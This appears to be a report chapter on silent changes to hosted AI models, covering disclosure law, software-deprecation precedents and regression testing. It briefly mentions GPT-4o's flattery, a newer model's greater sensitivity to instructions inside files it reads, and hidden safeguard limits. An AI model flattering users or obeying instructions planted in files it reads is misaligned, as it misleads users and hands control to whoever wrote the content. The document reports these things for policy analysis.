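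The duty falls on whoever sells the service to the consumer. A small firm that sells a homework app built on Gemini doesn't count as a consumer when it deals with Google, so Article 19 gives it no right to notice. The firm's own customers are consumers, so if Google redirects the model, the firm may have to explain to them a change that it didn't make and may not know about.

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models to prepare documentation for businesses that build the models into their own systems, keep it up to date and make it available to them. The documentation must give those businesses "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. This requirement has applied to new models since August 2025.

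The minimum documentation required by Annex XII of the EU AI Act includes a model's intended tasks, release date, general architecture, and the kinds and maximum length of its inputs and outputs. All of these could stay the same while a model became more flattering or started putting asterisks round its headings. A large change in ability would make the documentation out of date, but the Act sets no notice period for telling customers, and companies can withhold trade secrets. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also signed a voluntary code of practice under the Act. It commits them to updating the documentation for new versions of the same model and keeping the old documentation for ten years, which would at least help anyone trying to work out what had changed.

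**California's SB 53**, in force since January 2026, is aimed at catastrophic risks, such as an AI system helping someone make a biological weapon. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. A developer must publish a report before or when it releases a new model of this size "or a substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report must give the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on those uses. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments.

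The law doesn't define "substantially modified", but large developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial enough to require a report. A small change in tone or formatting is very unlikely to qualify, though a new round of training might, depending on the developer's criteria. The report is for the public and doesn't have to compare the new version with the old one. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, so a software developer whose application is broken by a modification can't use the law to recover the cost.

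### Why companies say less than they could

Security is the best reason for not announcing a change. If OpenAI published exactly which requests its router flags as suspected cyberattacks, attackers could rephrase theirs to avoid detection. A company that discovers a dangerous fault may also need to fix it before describing it. But these concerns justify withholding details or delaying an announcement, and rarely require a company to conceal that anything has changed. When Anthropic agreed to make Fable 5's limits on AI research visible, for example, it kept the limits in place.

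Companies also want to be able to change models quickly. OpenAI corrected much of GPT-4o's flattery with a new system prompt on the night it recognized the problem, and a compulsory two-week notice period would have delayed that fix. The case for speed is weaker when a change isn't urgent. Google could have released Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May and moved the `latest` alias two weeks later, while letting users request the new model by name in the meantime.

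A related worry is that people will stop reading update notices if there are too many. Releasebot has collected 163 updates for the Gemini API alone. Companies can send fewer notices by telling only the customers a change affects. OpenAI and Anthropic already do this when they retire a model, by emailing the developers actively using it.

Companies have a competitive reason to hide how they train their models, since a detailed account of a new reward signal would help rivals. But developers of downstream applications mostly don't need that account. They want to know that answers will be longer, or that the model will refuse more medical questions, and a competitor could discover this by using the product. Listing known regressions also makes a new model look worse. Companies are unlikely to give this as their reason for disclosing less, but it may explain why migration guides give so much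 more space to improvements.

Anthropic says it retires old models because they are expensive to keep running, since they occupy computers that could serve newer ones. It acknowledges that retiring them forces users to migrate and prevents researchers from repeating earlier studies. It has committed to preserving the weights and hopes to make old models available again one day. In its emailed notice, reproduced in *Deprecation notice*, OpenAI instead mentions reliability and simpler model choice.

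Hosting costs explain why a company retires a model but not why it redirects the old name to a replacement, since returning an error costs less than running the replacement. OpenAI lets some developers pay for dedicated computers that can run a model after its shutdown date. Google took a cheaper approach in September 2026 by closing the Gemini 2.5 models to new users to keep enough capacity for existing ones. This arrangement lasted until 1 December for 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash.

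## Where the comparison with software defaults holds and where it fails

The history of changed defaults suggests a rule for AI companies: announce a change in advance, warn the people affected and let them keep the old version for a while. Chishti and colleagues make the comparison directly. Developers of ordinary software get numbered versions of a library, which they can test and adopt when they choose, while a hosted model can change without any of this. The argument from precedent has five premises:

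1. Users rely on behaviour that nobody specified.
2. The provider can describe what changed.
3. A warning can reach the people affected.
4. Users can postpone the change.
5. The provider can keep the old behaviour available at a bearable cost.

Nobody needs a notice if the first premise is false, and part of the remedy doesn't work if one of the others is false. The table shows whether each premise holds for an installed library such as scikit-learn, a web browser, a model that a developer has pinned to one snapshot, and a chat product such as ChatGPT. For the pinned model, the change is the move to a newer version when the provider retires the snapshot.

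| Premise | Installed library | Web browser | Pinned model | Chat product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance on unspecified behaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Provider can describe the change | Usually | Usually | Settings, yes; new weights, only partly | Settings, yes; new weights, only partly |
| Warning can reach those affected | If somebody reads the program's output | Site authors, sometimes; visitors, rarely | Developers, by email; their customers, rarely | Yes, if the company puts it on the screen |
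| Users can postpone | Indefinitely | Site authors, rarely | Until retirement | Rarely |
| Old behaviour is affordable | Yes | Usually | For a year or two | Prompts and settings, yes; weights, for a while |

### What users rely on and what providers can describe

The first premise holds everywhere, even for details that seem trivial. Chromium's *Blink principles of web compatibility* (2017), a guide from the open-source project behind Chrome, mentions a popular business application that depended on the browser having nothing called `window.Report`. When Chrome added something with that name, the application broke and Google had to rush out a new release.

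Developers depend on models in equally unplanned ways. Claude Fable 5.1 usually followed a line in the prompt such as "answer directly without deliberating", so an application could set a low limit on reply length and still get an answer. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, that line doesn't stop Fable 5.2 from thinking at medium effort or above. Thinking counts towards the limit, so the model can reach it before starting the answer.

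The second premise is much weaker for models. The committee could describe the `parseInt` change in one sentence because it had altered one rule. Retraining a model adjusts a vast number of weights together and can shift many behaviours at once, with no changed line to point to. The company has to test the model to find out what changed, so it can list only the differences it tested for or happened to notice.

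OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* shows how varied changes in model behaviour can be. GPT-6 Astra is more likely than earlier models to stop and ask a question, and it can be more sensitive to instructions in the files it reads. It also tends to use lists and tables, may delegate less work to other agents than a developer wants, and can run broader tests than a small coding task needs. OpenAI suggests prompts to adjust each of these behaviours, but advises developers to try the prompts on their own work.

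The software precedent applies almost without adjustment to changed default settings, which are far easier to describe than other changes in model behaviour. Anthropic warns developers moving from Claude Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.2 that the default effort rises from medium to high. It adds that "the request succeeds" and that the only signs are different costs, waiting times and results. OpenAI likewise documented that GPT-5.5 preserves more detail in images when a request omits the detail setting.

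Researchers are trying to automate the search for systematic differences between models without a list of what to look for. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, compared two approaches. One uses a language model to describe the differences in words. The other uses a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a neural network's activity into features that people can interpret. An improved version of the first approach did about as well as the second. Providers could run such tools before a release, but they still couldn't announce differences the tools missed.

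### Warnings, delays and costs

A library can print a warning to the programmer using it, but browser makers have to find the developers of the affected pages. The Chromium project describes a case where this went badly. A bug in hammer.js, a popular library, was going to stop many mobile sites from scrolling once Chrome supported a new feature. Contacting the sites individually had almost no effect. It helped more to work with the library's maintainers on simple instructions that people would find when they searched for the problem. After the feature reached ordinary users, almost all the affected sites were fixed within a week.

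AI companies have an advantage over software vendors in identifying and warning the developers a change affects, because every developer who calls their API has an account. Anthropic lets customers export a record of which models they call, though it tells people who use Claude through a cloud platform not to rely on its emails about model retirements. A provider can also count the requests that leave out a setting and so use its default, but it would have to read applications' prompts to count how many depend on short answers.

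Longer notice seems to help. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched GitHub, where programmers publish code, for edits that replaced retired models and services. Of the edits that followed Anthropic's notices of 60 to 114 days, 89% came after the shutdown. For OpenAI's Assistants API, which had a year's notice, the figure was 13%. Across the study, the odds of a late edit fell by about three quarters when the notice was about 2.7 times as long. But the companies and products differ, and a late edit to an abandoned hobby project may not have mattered to anyone. In applications that only sent prompts, the median edit added six lines, though testing the new model may have taken much longer than typing them.

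How long users can put off a change varies even more. According to *AI Assurance* (2026), a pinned library should work the same way for years, while providers retire hosted models 12 to 18 months after general release. This slightly overstates the stability of pinned libraries, since the `memcpy` change reached Flash through a separate library that Flash relied on. But hosted models still give users less time, and some AI companies don't clearly offer pinning at all. *Silent Updates* (2026) found that all nine providers it examined had versioned model names, but only five documented a snapshot that developers could pin. Only two published a list showing which snapshot each alias currently pointed to.

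The main reason for the difference is cost. Users keep old copies of scikit-learn on their own computers, which costs the maintainers nothing. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* estimates that the cost and complexity of serving models grow roughly in proportion to the number of models available.

The fifth premise therefore eventually fails for old weights, but it holds for much of the configuration around them. An old system prompt is only text and an old default is a single value, so a company could let existing users keep either for months after a change, although a default that makes the model think longer costs more to run.

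### The browser as the closest match

A model alias or a chat product is much more like a browser than a library, which is the usual starting point for comparisons with software. A web developer can't choose which version of Chrome a visitor uses, so when Google updates the browser, a page may behave differently even though its developer has changed nothing. An API developer who calls an alias is in the same position when the provider points it at a new snapshot, and so is a company whose staff use ChatGPT. The API developer can often avoid this by pinning a snapshot, but the web developer and the ChatGPT user can't.

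Browser makers have had to develop ways of changing software for users who never agreed to the changes. At Chromium, three of the people responsible for its interfaces must approve any substantial breaking change. They look first at the share of page views it would affect, and consider 0.1% large and 0.001% small but not trivial. Chrome users open about 771 billion pages a month, so breaking even 0.0001% of them would frustrate somebody about every three seconds.

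Usage counts can badly understate the harm a change will cause. Chromium removed one type of address, `filesystem:`, from embedded pages when its measured usage was 0.0000008%. The removal seemed so safe that Chromium gave no warning period, but it severely broke the software of customers who ran Chrome on public kiosks. Many businesses don't report usage, so their pages are missing from the counts. AI providers don't have this gap in their data because they receive every request. But when a retrained model starts writing longer answers, they have nothing as definite as a type of address to count.

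Chrome also has test versions that site authors can try before a change reaches everyone. If even one or two people report a problem during testing, the Chromium project expects about a hundred times as much trouble after the full release. A lack of reports is weak evidence that a change is safe, particularly since businesses rarely use the test versions. An AI company gives developers a similar trial if it releases a new model some time before switching the alias to it.

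### Why old tests don't carry over neatly

Software developers rerun their old tests on a new version to see whether anything has broken, a practice called *regression testing*. *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (Ma, Yang and Kästner, 2023) examines what happens when developers try this with models, where the vendor controls the updates and can make them without telling anyone. The paper gives three reasons why ordinary regression tests work poorly for models: a single wrong answer no longer proves that something is broken, small differences in a prompt matter a great deal, and the same request can produce different answers.

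Ma and colleagues asked five GPT-3.5 models to label 1,000 website comments and 174 GitHub discussions as toxic or non-toxic, using four prompts. They compared every older model with every newer one, which gave 80 combinations, and accuracy fell in 47 of them (58.8%). Few developers would make some of these upgrades. Between consecutive releases, accuracy fell in 16 of 32 cases.

One of the updates had happened behind an alias, `gpt-3.5-turbo`. These are its results on the website comments:

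| Prompt | March 2023 version | June 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Short instruction before the text | 76.7% | 67.1% |
| Short instruction after the text | 74.3% | 74.5% |
| Detailed instruction | 91.5% | 92.8% |
| Short instruction with two examples | 73.3% | 77.4% |

OpenAI could not have truthfully announced that the new version was better or worse at this task, because that depended on how the developer worded the request.

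Whether an update is an improvement can also depend on the developer's data. An earlier update, from `text-davinci-002` to `text-davinci-003`, raised accuracy on the website comments by about 12 points on average but lowered it on the GitHub discussions by about 17. Ma and colleagues suspected a new training method. The new model may simply have called fewer things toxic. Only 41 of the 1,000 comments were toxic, so a program that always answered "non-toxic" would score 95.9% on them, better than any of the models did. On GitHub it would score 57.5%. Across the updates, 90% of the GitHub regressions were on toxic discussions, which fits this explanation. If it is right, one line could have described the change, but each customer would still have had to work out whether it was an improvement.

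Ma and colleagues ran each item 20 times with some randomness to measure how much answers varied. In 63.8% of regressions, the model had given the same answer every time, which suggests that most regressions were not just ordinary variation between runs.

They recommend testing by *slices*, groups of similar inputs that each get their own score. About 11% of individual predictions went from right to wrong across the updates, too many for a developer to treat each one as a failed test, but an overall average hides where the problems are. Xu and Wu's 50 runs per item give more detail than slices but cost far more to run.

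### A one-word label for each customer message

Suppose an online shop asks a model to label each customer message `refund`, `delivery` or `other`, and its software sends the message to the matching team. The prompt ends with "Reply with only the label."

An instruction in a prompt gives much weaker protection against a changed default than the 10 in `parseInt(x, 10)`. The function's rules fix the meaning of the 10, whereas a model has to interpret the instruction, and an update can change how it does so. In a trial by Chishti and colleagues, some Claude models added explanations to their answers when the prompt asked for code only.

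An instruction written for an older model can also have too strong an effect on a newer one. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* advises developers to remove lines such as "double-check your answer", because the model already checks its work and the line only adds to the cost. If a code review prompt says "be conservative", Opus 5 may take this literally and report fewer problems.

The shop's software can also *validate* each reply by checking that it is exactly one of the three labels, and send anything else to a person. This catches a label in bold, a polite sentence, a refusal or an empty reply, and so turns an unsignalled change into a signalled one. But the check misses a valid label that is wrong, such as `delivery` for a request for money back.

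*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) notes that some services can force the output into a required format, which prevents formatting errors altogether. However, the feature may not be available after an upgrade. For example, organisations that manage their own encryption keys can use it with Claude Opus 5.5 but not with Fable 5.2. Forcing the format can also hide uncertainty, because a model that would have replied "unclear" must instead produce one of the allowed labels.

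Customers who pin a model version are not affected when the provider moves an alias to a new model. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) treats a call to an alias such as `gpt-4o` as a fault in the code. It recommends a dated name such as `gpt-4o-2024-11-20` and calls such names immutable. However, that depends on the provider keeping its promise not to change them, and Google has redirected dated names. Pinning also doesn't protect against faults in the serving software.

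When the shop has to switch snapshots, it can run both the old and the new one several times on messages its staff have labelled by hand. This will catch valid but wrong labels if the test includes the right kind of message. Suppose 2% of customers write sarcastic complaints, and accuracy on these falls from 90% to 50%. Overall accuracy drops by only 0.8 points, which the shop could easily dismiss as chance. A separate test on 100 sarcastic complaints would make the fall obvious.

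Finally, the shop can do a parallel run, sending every real message to both versions for a week while acting only on the old version's label. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models, gives a simple measure of the difference between versions:

D = Pr[g₁(x) ≠ g₂(x)],

where g₁(x) and g₂(x) are the outcomes that the old and new versions choose for request x. If they disagree on 300 of 10,000 messages, D is 3%, and the staff have 300 messages to read. Some of the new labels may be better. The staff may also find kinds of message that nobody thought to include in the tests.

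Some disagreements would occur even if nothing had changed. If a model labels an ambiguous message `refund` 90% of the time and `other` 10% of the time, two runs of the same version will disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). The shop can estimate how often this happens by running the old version twice on some messages. A parallel run can't reveal mistakes that both versions make, and it roughly doubles the bill while it lasts.

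| What goes wrong | Instruction | Validation | Pinning | Repeated tests | Parallel run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The label arrives in bold or inside a sentence | Sometimes prevents it | Catches it | Postpones it | Catch it | Catches it |
| Thinking uses up the limit and the reply is empty | Little help | Catches it | Postpones it | Catch it | Catches it |
| Wrong label on a kind of message in the tests | Little help | No help | Postpones it | Catch it | Catches it |
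| Wrong label on a kind of message missing from the tests | Little help | No help | Postpones it | No help | Catches it if such messages arrive |
| A serving fault affects 1% of requests | No help | Only if it spoils the format | No help | Rarely catch it | Only if it affects one version more |

A parallel run requires access to both versions at once. A shop that pins its model has that access until the old version's retirement date, but a shop that uses an alias may lose the old version as soon as the model changes. Somebody who pastes customer messages into ChatGPT can't do a parallel run or pin the model, but can write a clear instruction, check the replies and rerun a few old examples from time to time.

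### The case against strict notice duties

A strict notice duty would require a provider to announce every behavioural change a fixed time before it takes effect. The most serious objection is that some behaviour, such as GPT-4o's flattery, is too harmful to leave in place for that long. Browser makers face the same problem. Chromium stopped web pages from sending visitors to `data:` addresses, which contain the page's content in the address itself. Such visits made up 0.05% of all navigations, which Chromium's developers considered substantial, but criminals were using these addresses to imitate other sites and steal passwords.

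People may also ignore notices if there are too many, as owners of sites using hammer.js mostly did. Fable 5's hidden limits on AI research are a partial counterexample. Goldman reports that Anthropic disclosed them in one paragraph of a 319-page system card, and critics found it within hours. But a routine change to a system prompt doesn't attract the thousands of readers that a major launch does.

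A third objection is that stability can preserve a bad default. Gmail's mobile site relied on a quirk in how Chrome and Safari drew the borders of boxes, so it looked wrong in Firefox, which followed the standard. Nobody was actively maintaining the site, and Google couldn't justify fixing it while it worked in Chrome. Chromium removed the quirk before the Gmail team had promised to adapt the site. If Chromium had waited until no important site depended on the old behaviour, Firefox users might have kept seeing the fault for years.

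All three objections are mainly about delay, and a company can disclose a change without delaying it. It can fix a dangerous fault immediately and publish a dated note the same day, and it can replace a bad default without waiting for everyone to agree. Customers don't have to read every note, either. If the shop's labels go wrong on Thursday, its programmer can look up what the provider changed on Wednesday, which is much quicker than searching the shop's own code for a fault that isn't there.

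A note published on the day of a change doesn't help the customers whose refund requests went to the wrong team overnight. The provider can announce that it has installed new weights or altered a prompt, but it can't announce effects or bugs that it hasn't discovered. And a note that mentions only "general improvements" would satisfy a badly written disclosure requirement without informing the shop of what changed.

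Part of the security argument for secrecy also holds, because hiding a safeguard keeps people who try to get around it from learning at once whether an attempt has worked. Anthropic estimated that Fable 5's hidden limits would affect only about 0.03% of traffic, but users could not know which requests were affected. Anthropic's safeguards for cybersecurity and biology had notified users from the start, which weakens the case for hiding the Fable 5 safeguard. When Anthropic agreed to make it visible, it warned that the safeguard might flag more harmless requests while it was being refined.

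### Are the remembered failures typical?

The case for requiring notice depends heavily on well-known changes that went wrong. Hardly anyone writes about a changed default that caused no trouble, so these examples make an ordinary change look riskier than it is.

Between April 2013 and March 2017, Chromium's reviewers considered more than 200 proposals for breaking changes and approved some version of about 85% of them. Several of the changes Chromium describes drew no complaints. One broke a way of embedding images that more than 0.01% of page views used, but usually only a small icon disappeared, and nobody reported a problem for at least three releases. Chromium received many complaints when it removed a set of drawing functions with about a tenth of that usage. The number of people who use a feature is evidently a poor guide to how much they will mind losing it.

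Chromium chose these examples to illustrate its principles, so they don't show what share of the 200 did harm. The `parseInt` change showed that a lack of complaints doesn't prove a change is safe. Harmless changes go unrecorded, and so do harmful ones if nobody traces the harm to its cause. Untraced harmful changes are probably more common in AI models than in other software, because a worse answer is still plausible text.

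Even less is known about how often changes to AI models cause harm. OpenAI's engineers reviewed more than 100 API changes during the Codex investigation and found only small faults, which suggests that most changes are harmless, but this was one product over a short period. The 58.8% that Ma and colleagues report is the share of test results that got worse, which is weak evidence of how many applications were harmed. Providers could supply a better figure, since they know how many changes they have made and how many they later had to reverse. Until they do, a duty that takes little work per change, such as keeping a dated public log, is easier to justify than a compulsory delay for every change.
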